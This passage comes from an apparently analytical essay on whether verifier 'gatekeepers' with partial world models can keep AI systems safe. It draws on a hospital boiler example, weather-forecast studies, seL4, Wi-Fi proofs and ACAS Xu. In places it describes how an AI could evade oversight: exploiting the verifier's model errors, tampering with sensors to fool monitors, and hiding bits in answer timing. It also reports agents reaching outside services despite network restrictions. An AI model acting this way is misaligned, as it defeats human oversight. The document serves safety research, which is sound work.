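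A chess server prevents this by rejecting illegal moves and keeping the file out of the program's reach. The rules are a reliable model of what the program can do partly because the server enforces them. Engineers can sometimes enforce limits in other settings too. For example, a mechanical stop on a hot-water valve limits how far it can open, whatever command the AI sends, so the verifier can rely on that limit as it relies on the rules of chess. But no comparable device can limit how a patient might react to a notice on the ward.

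## Accuracy on average and accuracy where the AI steers

Even the highly accurate model of the chess rules that Skalse hoped for would make a few mistakes, and a chess program might run into them far more often than the model's testers did. A gatekeeper therefore needs a world model that is accurate in the situations the AI brings about, which high accuracy on typical cases doesn't ensure.

### The assumption behind the error estimate

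Dalrymple and colleagues estimate the chance that a guarantee holds for n steps as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is an upper limit on the model's chance of error at each step. If e is 0.0001, a guarantee for 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of holding.

This value of e has to hold on the path the AI takes, but developers will usually have measured it on other cases, such as records of how people ran the system before. Suppose the hospital's engineers check the model's predictions for 10,000 past commands to the hot-water valves and find one error, on a command that happened to contain the pattern of signals that makes the older valves open fully. If future commands resemble past ones, e is about 0.0001 and the guarantee for 1,000 commands has about a 90% chance of holding. But an AI that has a reason to open the valves fully may send that pattern in its first command, and the guarantee would then fail.

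In the cases in between, suppose the AI meets no situation more than C times as often as the tests did. The world model's average error per step is then at most C × e, where e is its average error per step in the tests. If e is 0.0001 and C is 10, the limit is 0.001, or about one error in 1,000 steps. If the AI meets a situation that never came up in the tests, no value of C is large enough, and the tests set no limit on the error there. A gatekeeper can keep C low by refusing commands unlike those in the tests, but it would then block the AI's most original plans.

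An AI can also find the model's mistakes without looking for them. Suppose the hospital's AI draws up plans for running the boiler and carries out the cheapest one that the gatekeeper clears. One plan in ten is dangerous, and the dangerous plans are cheaper because they skip a safety step. The world model clears every safe plan and, by mistake, a random 1% of the dangerous ones, so it is right about 99.9% of all plans. If the AI considers 100 plans, 10 of them dangerous, the chance that at least one dangerous plan gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If it considers 10,000 plans, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The AI picks a dangerous plan whenever any get through, because they are cheaper than the safe ones.

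Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, call this *model exploitation*. A system that trains inside a learned simulator may find behaviour that scores well only because of the simulator's mistakes and fails in reality. The attacks on KataGo were similar, except that an opponent steered the program into positions it misjudged.

A model that is exact for every permitted command stays exact however well the AI plans. But if a model has errors, an AI that searches more widely is more likely to hit one, so the model can become less safe as the AI improves, even if the list of permitted commands never changes.

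A world model as capable as the AI, measured by average accuracy, would still not be enough for safety. Suppose the AI and the world model each judge 99.9% of plans correctly but make different mistakes. An AI trying to get a dangerous plan past the gatekeeper could pick one that it correctly judges dangerous but the world model wrongly judges safe.

### A million chess positions

Suppose developers test a learned model of the rules of chess on a million randomly chosen legal positions, and it makes no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in a million, so the developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that.

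Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. An error rate of 3 in a million would leave the model wrong about more than 10³⁹ of them, and a strong player might steer the game toward one. To bring the upper limit on the number of wrong positions below one, the developers would need more than 10⁴⁵ random tests, which is more than the number of legal positions.

The choice of test positions matters too. Most legal positions look nothing like those in real games, so a million random ones may include none that anybody has ever played. If the developers took positions from recorded games, they would miss unusual ones, such as those in which one side has three knights. These are rare because a player can get a third knight only by moving a pawn to the far end of the board and turning it into a knight, and a queen is nearly always better. If the model mishandled such positions, a program that gained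 from the mistake could make a third knight on purpose.

The figure of 10³⁹ is only what the test fails to rule out. A model that has learned how knights move will probably be right about them nearly everywhere. If people can read the model, they may be able to confirm this for every position, without testing any, by comparing the model with the rule book. Otherwise they have only the test results, which apply to positions chosen in the same way as the test positions.

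### An error limit that holds everywhere

A stronger condition is that the model's error is at most e for *every* state and *every* action. Error here means the largest difference between the probability the model gives to any set of next states and the true probability. The model then misjudges the probability of harm within H steps by at most

H × e,

whatever the AI does.

To see why, suppose reality and the model run side by side from the same starting state. Because their probabilities differ by at most e, their random outcomes can be paired so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. The chance that they separate within H steps is at most H × e, and until they separate, harm occurs in both or in neither. This bound holds for any strategy the AI uses, because the limit on the error covers every action it could choose.

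A verifier can add this limit to the probability of harm, q, that it calculates for a plan using the model. The true probability is at most q + He, so a sound gatekeeper can pass the plan if that sum is within the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 in 100,000, the plan has 1,000 steps and q is 2 in 100,000. If e is 5 in 100 million, the sum is 7 in 100,000 and the plan passes. If e doubles to 10 in 100 million, the sum rises to 12 in 100,000 and the gatekeeper blocks the same plan.

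A crude model can make it easier to limit error in states that nobody has tested. For example, if nothing else heats the hospital's tank, the energy limit on warming holds even on days unlike any in the records. In a nondeterministic model, only events that the model doesn't allow for count as errors. People can therefore reduce e by making the model allow for more events, though this also blocks more good outputs.

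This favours the defenders, since a gatekeeper may be better off with a vague model that holds everywhere than with one that forecasts in as much detail as the AI but sometimes fails. But a vague model helps only where people know limits that always hold, and they know these for the boiler but not for how patients react to notices.

### Forecasting weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting shows how models that do well on average perform in conditions they have never seen. AI forecasting models learn from a few decades of past weather. Physics-based models solve equations for how air moves, and those equations don't change when the weather breaks a historical record.

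*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The records were the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The weather in 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times, counting each place and time separately.

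Over the whole year, the AI models mostly beat HRES, but on the record-breaking events HRES beat all three at almost every range, from one day to more than a week ahead. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling.

Some of this growth comes from how the researchers selected the events. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees and the record is 41. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 40. On days that reach 42, this forecast is 2 degrees too low, although no other forecast would have had a lower expected squared error. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that errors growing with the margin therefore don't prove that AI models can't handle new conditions. To address the selection problem, Zhang and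 colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the weather, passed the record, and HRES still did better.

Zhang then joined a re-examination, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used forecasts for 2022 and counted both missed records and false alarms. The table compares HRES with Aurora, which generally did best of the study's three AI models. A miss is a record the model failed to forecast, and the false-alarm figure is the share of forecast records that didn't happen.

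| Type of record | HRES: missed | HRES: false alarms | Aurora: missed | Aurora: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47% | 65% | 73% | 29% |
| Cold | 49% | 46% | 65% | 22% |
| Wind | 62% | 62% | 90% | 36% |

HRES does better on a score computed only from records that occurred. At longer ranges, the AI models do better on a score that penalises false alarms more than misses. For a gatekeeper, a miss would let harm through and a false alarm would block a good output. HRES is therefore closer to being sound, but a gatekeeper that relied on it would still miss nearly half of the heat records.

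Biegert and colleagues also found that the four models' forecasts held roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's held somewhat less. The models differed mainly in how readily they forecast a record. People could therefore use an AI model more cautiously by treating forecasts slightly short of a record as warnings. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that, after such an adjustment, AI models are more informative than physics-based ones in most settings. But Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that this method adjusts the forecasts using the same events on which it then scores them, so nobody can yet count on the same gains for future records.

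Newer AI systems produce dozens of possible futures instead of one forecast. In the example above, half of those futures would reach 42 degrees, so the danger would be visible. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such systems with the European Centre's physics-based equivalent over land in 2022. The AI systems did 18 to 34% better on record heat two days ahead, and 2 to 10% better ten days ahead, on a score that counts both misses and false alarms. They also did better on record cold, but results for wind were mixed. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI systems of this kind miss far fewer heat records than the physics-based system.

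So AI forecasters no longer always do worse than physics-based ones on unprecedented weather. But a better score doesn't always mean better forecasts of the events themselves. For heat far beyond the old records, WeatherNext 2, one of the four AI systems, scored 61% better than the physics-based system two days ahead. In the 28 cases where such heat occurred, its forecasts were 18% worse, though that is a small sample and some cases may belong to the same heatwave. Its better score came mainly from raising fewer false alarms, since the physics-based system had forecast such heat eight times as often as it happened. For cold far beyond the records, WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the physics-based system's error on the events themselves.

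None of these comparisons tests how a model performs when something steers towards its weak points. An AI might choose a plan because the model would miss its effects, whereas heatwaves occur regardless of whether forecasters would miss them.

### Predicting the effect of an action

A model can predict everything in its records correctly and still be wrong about what will happen when an AI acts. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives an example from driving. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but safety engineers need to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. Zou draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes predicting what is likely from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions.

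Suppose the hospital's staff have only ever used the boiler's high setting when the tank was cool. In the records, the tank passed 50 degrees on 9 of the 900 days on the low setting and on none of the 100 days on the high setting. A model that learned only from the settings and the results would rate the high setting as safer. Its predictions would be good as long as the staff ran the boiler the same way. But if an AI chose the high setting when the tank was already at 48 degrees, the water would soon be too hot.

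Adding the starting temperature to the model only partly solves this. The staff never used the high setting with a warm tank, so the model can't learn from the records what would happen. More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the gap, because they would lack that combination too. Somebody has to try that combination or work out the result from physics.

Dalrymple's sample specification needs this second kind of prediction because it compares what happens under the AI with what would have happened under a controller that did nothing. An AI that predicts the hospital's records very well may have the same gap. A world model that only matched the AI at predicting the records might have it too, while a much simpler model based on the burner's power would not.

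### Keeping several theories at once

Some defenders want the gatekeeper to track many possible models instead of relying on one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many machine-learning methods tend to make confident mistakes in new situations, and say that Bayesian inference solves this problem in principle. It gives every possible model a probability and updates these probabilities as data come in, so models that fit the data equally well keep the same relative probabilities.

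For example, suppose nobody has ever run the hospital's boiler on high for more than eight minutes. One theory is that the burner control jams after eight minutes, and another is that it doesn't. Both predict the existing records equally well, so if the jam theory started with a probability of 1%, it still has 1%. A method that keeps only the most likely theory would discard the jam theory and pass a ten-minute run. A gatekeeper that kept both would calculate a risk of up to 1%, far above one in ten thousand, and block the run until somebody had safely tested the control.

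Exact Bayesian inference usually takes far too much computing. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to approximate it, either with neural networks that sample theories according to their probability or with programs that revise a set of theories as new data arrive. Both methods should get closer to the exact answer with more computing.

Skalse and the critic disagreed about how much this would help. Skalse described neural networks that had learned the wrong pattern from their training data. One was trained to distinguish types of military tank but learned to distinguish night from day. Another was trained to collect coins but learned to go right. He thought a method that kept track of the other plausible patterns would be less likely to make such mistakes, or would at least show when it was unsure.

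The critic replied that everything depends on the *prior*, the theories' probabilities before any data come in. If the prior favours the same patterns that ordinary networks learn, most of the surviving theories will share the same mistake. In the hospital, if the jam theory started with a probability of one in a billion, the gatekeeper would pass the ten-minute run. And if people knew of a better prior, the critic didn't see why they couldn't train ordinary networks to follow it.

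Skalse accepted that, with the same prior, a Bayesian method would eventually behave much like a large collection of networks. He still thought it might need less computing and be easier to prove things about, but he wasn't claiming that Bayesian methods solve the problem in practice. The critic expected smarter models to understand new situations well enough. He was more worried about a model that understands the danger but doesn't report it, and he didn't see how keeping more theories would help with that.

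The weather studies give each side some support. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. Combining several such models would therefore help less than if their errors were independent, as the critic would expect. The systems that forecast many possible futures did much better, which fits Skalse's view that keeping track of alternatives is useful in new conditions. But Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that these systems also differ from the physics-based one in other ways, so the results don't isolate the benefit of forecasting probabilities.

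### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor can catch some of the model's mistakes. In Skalse's chess example, if an opponent made a move that the model had ruled out, this would reveal a mistake, and the developers could then shut the program down.

Shutting an AI down isn't always safe, though. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't just stop working on the road. They want such a system to have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup can have a more modest specification than the main AI, such as stopping the car safely instead of reaching the destination, and it should rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

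In one version of this arrangement, called a *black-box simplex architecture*, the gatekeeper checks before each step only that the backup could still rescue the system afterwards, so nobody has to prove that the AI's whole plan is safe. In the hospital, the backup might turn off the burner, but the hot metal could still warm the water by up to half a degree. The tank must stay at or below 50 degrees, so the gatekeeper lets the AI heat for another minute only if the water will end the minute at 49.5 degrees or lower. At 48.8 degrees it allows the minute, because the water can reach at most 49.3 by then. At 49.2 degrees the water could reach 49.7, so the backup takes over.

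This makes the check more useful without a better model. With a check every minute, the gatekeeper can let the AI start the fifteen-minute run it originally refused, and stop the run early only if the water gets too warm. The model has to be right about the next minute and about the backup, but not about the full fifteen minutes.

Letting the AI's permission lapse after a short period makes verification easier, but splitting a long run into short ones doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. If e is 0.0001, each period of 100 steps has about a 99% chance of going as the proof requires. Ten such periods in a row have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰), the same as one run of 1,000 steps. Shorter periods reduce the risk only if people use the pauses, for example to take new measurements, correct the model or stop an AI that has begun to behave unexpectedly.

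### Harms that come to light too late

A monitor can prevent harm only if some measurable sign appears while the backup can still act. The tank's temperature meets this condition because the water warms slowly enough for a sensor to track. But if an AI publishes a password or sends instructions for making a poison, the first sign that the model was wrong may be the message itself, and a backup cannot undo the disclosure once people have read it.

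Some harms show no sign until long after their cause. Legionella bacteria, which can cause a severe lung infection, multiply in lukewarm water, and people usually fall ill two days to two weeks after breathing in contaminated droplets. Suppose the hospital adds a rule against infections, and its model wrongly predicts that water at 43 degrees is free of bacteria. If forty patients shower each day and the first falls ill after five days, the patients will have taken 200 showers before anyone has a reason to doubt the model.

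Small probabilities are also hard to check during operation. If the model puts the risk of a scald at one in ten thousand per day and the true figure is one in a thousand, the first evidence of the error will be a scald, which will take years to occur on average. Even then, one scald wouldn't prove the model wrong, because the model gave it some probability.

An AI that steers can delay the warning even further. KataGo's estimate of its chances often stayed high until its ring of stones was probably past saving, so an alarm based on that estimate would have come too late. An AI could also tamper with the sensors so that their false readings match the model's predictions, which would leave the monitor with no discrepancy to detect.

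Engineers can sometimes get an earlier warning by measuring signs that come before the harm. The hospital could test its water for bacteria every week instead of waiting for patients to fall ill, or record every time the water temperature comes within a degree of the limit. But somebody has to know in advance which signs come before which harms, and the monitor can only be as good as the part of the world model that links them.

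## Partial models of software and machines

Skalse argued that partial models already work, citing cryptographic protocols, programs with fixed limits on their running time, and bridges. Engineers have relied on all three for decades, so there is a record of what their models left out and what happened as a result.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, and both end up with the same new key for encrypting their traffic. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), He, Sundararajan and colleagues modeled the messages, the keys and an attacker who can read, block or forge anything sent over the air but can't break the encryption. Their model left out the phone's user and nearly everything else. They proved that the attacker never learns the key, and that the phone and the access point can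 each be sure who the other is.

Twelve years later, Vanhoef and Piessens broke the protocol in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) without learning the key. The access point resends the third message if it doesn't receive the fourth, so an attacker could block the fourth and make the phone install the same key again. This resets a counter that must never repeat a number under one key, because an eavesdropper can compare two messages encrypted with the same number and work out what they contain. Both theorems were still true, but the model left out when the phone installs the key and what then happens to the counter.

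The omission was serious because the flaw affected almost every device with Wi-Fi, but the missing piece was small. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built a model that includes key installation and the counters, and proved that the repaired protocol resists these attacks. They didn't have to predict anything about people or radio waves. The 2005 model was good enough for the properties its builders had chosen, but they had chosen too few, and this became obvious only when someone found a working attack.

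Proofs of this kind also assume that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems fast enough to break the encryption. Mathematicians believe this but haven't proved it. An AI that discovered a fast method would know something the model rules out, which is the situation the critic worries about.

### A gatekeeper inside Linux

Linux already has a small gatekeeper. Users can load short programs into its kernel through a feature called eBPF, and a verifier checks each program before it runs. The verifier follows the paths the program could take and, like Astrée, calculates a range for each variable, without predicting what data the program will receive. It rejects any program it can't show will stay within its own memory and finish. It also stops after examining a million instructions, so it rejects some harmless programs.

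But a limit on instructions doesn't strictly limit running time, because eBPF programs can call kernel functions whose code the verifier doesn't examine. In *Kernel Extension Verification is Untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) got a program past the verifier that could keep the kernel busy for practically as long as its author liked. The program nested calls to one such function, which repeats a task. The verifier can also contain mistakes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that an AI code review found a new one.

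### A bridge that swayed

To show that a bridge will survive an earthquake, an engineer needs a model of how the ground shakes, how stiff the bridge is and how strong its materials are. As Skalse said, the calculation leaves out the climate. A safety margin covers much of the remaining uncertainty.

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, shows how such a model can fail. It opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed alarmingly from side to side. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, traced the swaying to feedback between the bridge and the people walking on it, which the designers hadn't allowed for. Every step pushes slightly sideways, and when the ground moves, walkers adjust their steps in a way that adds to the movement. In one test the swaying stayed small until about 160 people were walking on a span, then grew quickly.

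The engineers fixed the bridge with dampers, devices that absorb movement. To choose them, they had to measure how strongly a crowd can push, but they didn't have to predict how any particular crowd would walk.

Bridge design rules are also written for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule and fails in a way the rules don't cover. An AI that searches for the cheapest design might also find such a design, as in the example of the boiler plans. So the good record of bridges built by honest engineers is weaker evidence about bridges that an AI designs.

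### The seL4 kernel

A kernel divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs. seL4 is a very small kernel, with about 8,700 lines of C. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the code never does anything its specification forbids. Later proofs extended this to the machine code and showed that one program can't read or change another's memory without permission. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-QED* that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

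The model covers the kernel's code and the relevant behaviour of the processor. It treats the other programs as nondeterministic, meaning they may make any request in any order. The guarantee therefore holds even if one of them is a brilliant AI, so a simple model can constrain a far more capable system. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a practical test on an unmanned helicopter whose mission computer ran on seL4. Professional hackers received full control of one part of that computer but couldn't break out of it.

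The seL4 proofs do not cover timing, as the developers had always pointed out, so they remained correct when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018. These two families of attack use small timing differences to read secrets from other programs. The differences arise because a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory and make some later operations slightly quicker.

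In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues changed seL4 to divide up or clear the shared parts of the processor when switching between programs. This works only where the processor lets software clear them. Closing the gap completely would take different hardware, not just a better model of the software.

### Collision avoidance in the air

ACAS X warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined it in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Their model leaves out engines, weather and passengers. It assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line and that the pilot follows the advice with a limited delay and a minimum acceleration. The safety requirement is that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100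 feet vertically at the same time.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and will be within 500 feet horizontally in 25 seconds. The system advises one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. She reacts after 5 seconds, and her climb rate then increases by 8 feet per second each second, so she reaches the advised rate about 3 seconds later, having climbed 39 feet. She climbs another 422 feet in the remaining 17 seconds or so. If the other aircraft stays level, she will be 461 feet above it, which is plenty. But if it climbs at a steady 20 feet per second, it will have climbed 500 feet and will be only 39 feet above her.

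Jeannin and colleagues proved which combinations of position, speed and advice are safe under their assumptions. They then compared the result with the advice given by a development version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted.

ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns to the left or right. Its table of advice was so large that engineers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved some properties of individual networks, such as how they rate the available advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. These properties concerned only the networks' outputs and did not establish that aircraft would stay apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) connected the networks to a model of flight and found collisions even when assuming perfect sensors,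 instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight.

A simple model is much better at exposing danger than at proving safety. If a system causes collisions even when the sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight, adding sensor errors and swerving intruders won't make it safe. But a proof of safety under the same assumptions covers only flights that match them. A gatekeeper needs a proof of safety, so its model has to overapproximate sensor errors and intruder maneuvers instead of leaving them out.

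In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried an earlier collision-avoidance system, which correctly told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this advice, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the system's advice.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

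Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system stores copies of the same data on several computers, which exchange messages to keep the copies consistent.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
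| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report success for an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once |

The researchers also searched the protocols, the rules by which the computers keep their copies consistent, and found no bugs there in more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs had worked on the hardest part.

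The faulty connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines long. In one system, the servers sent updates by a method that can deliver the same packet twice, while the algorithm assumed a perfectly reliable network. Networking textbooks describe this behaviour, so foreseeing it didn't require a more capable world model. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a set of tests for such connections that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern is much like the Wi-Fi flaw. The trouble came from the builders' wrong assumption about the program's immediate surroundings, not from distant events that only a superb forecaster could have predicted.

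### Cheaper proofs

Few projects will spend twenty person-years on proof for two person-years of programming. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this, because a proof checker rejects any faulty proof and the AI can try again. Events in 2026 largely supported his prediction. The developer Kim Morrison and the AI agent Claude Code wrote lean-zip, a verified library for compressing files, in about two months and 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Its main theorem is that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it gives back the original.

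*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which an AI agent attacked lean-zip, a program written in the language Lean, after its proofs had been removed. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean up to then. The other was in the unverified part of lean-zip that opens archives. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve enough memory.

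Lim and colleagues report that OSS-Verify, a larger project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, applied the method to 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of bugs. To avoid writing specifications, its developers reused the libraries' existing tests. Each test feeds arbitrary data to a library, and Claude had to prove that the test doesn't crash on any input below 64 megabytes. A separate program checks the proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines.

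Lim and colleagues object that such a test uses a library in only one way. In an example they constructed, a library lets programs open some data, read part of it and close it, but the test reads only once. If the data is 64 bytes long and another program reads 40 bytes and then 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof about the test is correct, but the library has a serious flaw, because the model leaves out the variety of programs that might use the library. Lim and colleagues have written replacement tests for 29 libraries that allow every legal sequence of calls, and they expect proofs about these to be considerably harder. They think the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it.

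Tests of AI bug-hunting support this. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, meaning places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Help Net Security reports that the model found 11 of them by reviewing the code, but 20 when the researchers told it the rule. Ability also mattered. Without the rules, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15, although newer models also remembered some of the older bugs from training. A good specification can evidently make up for some lack of capability in the checker, but someone has to know which rule to specify.

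Even the proof checker can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear valid. An AI under pressure to produce proofs might find such a bug before people do. One precaution is to run each proof through several independently written checkers, and Lean (2026) lists at least four for the Lean language.

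### "Never outside this trusted channel"

Skalse also suggested proving that an AI will never communicate outside a trusted channel. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI reached outside services despite restrictions on their network access, so such a guarantee would be valuable.

The specification sounds modest, but its difficulty depends on what counts as communicating. The computer scientist Butler Lampson pointed out in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) that a program forbidden to send messages can still pass on information by varying how heavily it uses a shared machine, if another program notices the delays. To rule this out, compare two possible runs, r and r′, that differ only in what the AI knows or decides. Let c(r) be everything the AI sends through the trusted channel in run r, and o(r) everything else that anyone outside can observe. Leaving chance aside, the requirement is

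if c(r) = c(r′), then o(r) = o(r′).

If o contains only network traffic, a model of the computer's network connections may be enough. If o also contains shared memory, a verified kernel such as seL4 can help. The model has to include the processor if o contains timing, and the building if o contains heat or power use, but the formula is the same in all these cases.

The trusted channel can also carry hidden information. Suppose the AI may send each answer in any of 60 one-second slots. Its choice of slot can convey log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, so a thousand answers could carry about 740 characters of hidden text. The operators could prevent this by sending every answer at the end of the minute, regardless of when the AI finished it. Users would wait longer, but nobody would need to model why some answers take the AI longer than others.

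This controls the route and timing of the answers but not their content. A person who reads an answer can pass on its contents anywhere, so a guarantee about the channel is only as valuable as the check on the content sent through it.

### A provably safe robot factory

The critic raised a harder case, asking how anyone would prove the safety of an extremely efficient, AI-designed factory that makes robots. He thinks a safeguard must be able to handle something like this before it makes powerful AI useful, and he finds it implausible that Dalrymple's plan could.

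What the factory's world model must cover depends on how much the specification promises:

| Promise | What the model has to cover | What could make it simpler |
|---|---|---|
| No machine strikes a worker | Speeds, stopping times, worn brakes, where people can be | Fences, and gates that open only when the machines have stopped |
| No fire or poisoning | Batteries, solvents, dust, ventilation, faulty deliveries | Small stocks of well-understood materials |
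| The controls work as designed | Software, processors, sensors, power cuts, intruders on the network | A verified kernel and separate safety switches |
| The finished robots don't injure customers | Homes, roads, children, repairs, later software updates | Weak motors, low speeds, a few fixed tasks |
| Nobody uses the robots to do harm | Buyers' intentions, other machines, the response of governments | Nothing that engineers can build into the factory alone |

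For the first promise, suppose a robot arm needs half a second to stop after a light beam detects somebody. If people approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, the beam has to be at least 0.8 metres outside the arm's reach. A worker running at 5 metres per second would cover 2.5 metres in that time and get hit. The builders could move the beam back and lose floor space, or put up a fence with a locked gate. With the fence, the proof depends on the lock and on nobody climbing over, instead of on how fast people move.

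The first three promises therefore look difficult but familiar. Engineers have partial models for each, and an AI could do much of the laborious proving. The last two are different because the robots leave the factory for customers' homes, which contain most of what the critic meant when he said that a variable can depend on anything.

Even inside the factory, safety may conflict with the efficiency that made the AI's design attractive. The AI might save money with a new battery chemistry that nobody else understands, or by having machines pass within centimetres of each other at high speed. A gatekeeper limited to familiar materials and wide clearances would reject both. The factory would then be safe, but perhaps not much better than one people could have designed themselves. The critic also doubted that people would accept the extra cost, a reasonable worry if their competitors don't have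 to.

### Building a more predictable world

The fence, the fixed time slots and the dampers on the bridge all change the system so that a simple model of it is true, and the builders don't need a better forecast. A fence, for example, can make a running worker and a walking one equivalent with respect to the arm, so the model can merge those states.

Proving that programs resist attack can help even against zero-days. Such a proof is usually easier than proving that a program's messages will never harm another program, which depends on the flaws of every program that might receive them. If the receiving programs are proven safe from corruption by any message, the gatekeeper no longer has to recognise dangerous ones. But the protection covers only what the proofs cover, and someone has to replace or verify every old program within the AI's reach.

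The work and computing required vary widely, and a fence needs little of either. seL4's developers kept their kernel small by leaving out file systems and most device drivers, so most of the work of verifying a complete system remains. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, the type of chip that runs the model. Anthropic also warns that its paper, formal description and running code may not fully agree.

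For physical machines, one must also show that the finished product matches the design. A proof about a circuit does not apply to a chip that a supplier has altered, and taking every chip apart to check would destroy it. Inspectors can test samples and watch production, but these methods provide evidence about the machine rather than a proof.

People can therefore use simpler machines instead of better prediction wherever they control the surroundings and can do without the lost abilities. A household robot with motors too weak to break a bone needs a much simpler model of the home, but it can't lift a patient out of bed.

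## Partial models of the human body and human behaviour

Engineers can fence off a robot arm or fit dampers to a footbridge, but they can't redesign the human body to make it easier to model. Even so, Skalse's most ambitious example of a partial model comes from medicine.

### A proof that a chemical is safe to swallow

In Skalse's example, a gatekeeper uses a detailed model of the human body to work out whether swallowing a chemical proposed by a drug-designing AI could do harm. The model could leave out how to manufacture the chemical or what it would cost, even if the AI knows a lot about both. Skalse acknowledged that running such a model on many chemicals would currently take too much computing, but thought people could plausibly build one before long with the help of AI tools.

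The example shows that a model can be much narrower than the AI, but not that it can be much weaker on the subjects they share. An AI that designs good drugs has presumably learned a great deal about how chemicals affect the body, which is what the model has to predict. If the model is much worse than the AI at predicting these effects, the gatekeeper will have to refuse many of the AI's best ideas.

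The specification has to state the dose, who takes the drug and which other medicines they use. Almost anything, even water, is harmful in a large enough dose. Thalidomide, which went on sale as a sedative in 1957, seemed safe for the adults who took it but caused severe malformations in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. A check using a very accurate model of an adult body might still have missed this harm.

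### The diabetes simulator

Regulators have already accepted a much smaller model of the body. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much glucose damages the organs over time, and too little (hypoglycaemia) can quickly make someone lose consciousness. An artificial pancreas measures glucose with a sensor under the skin, and a control program sets how much insulin a pump delivers.

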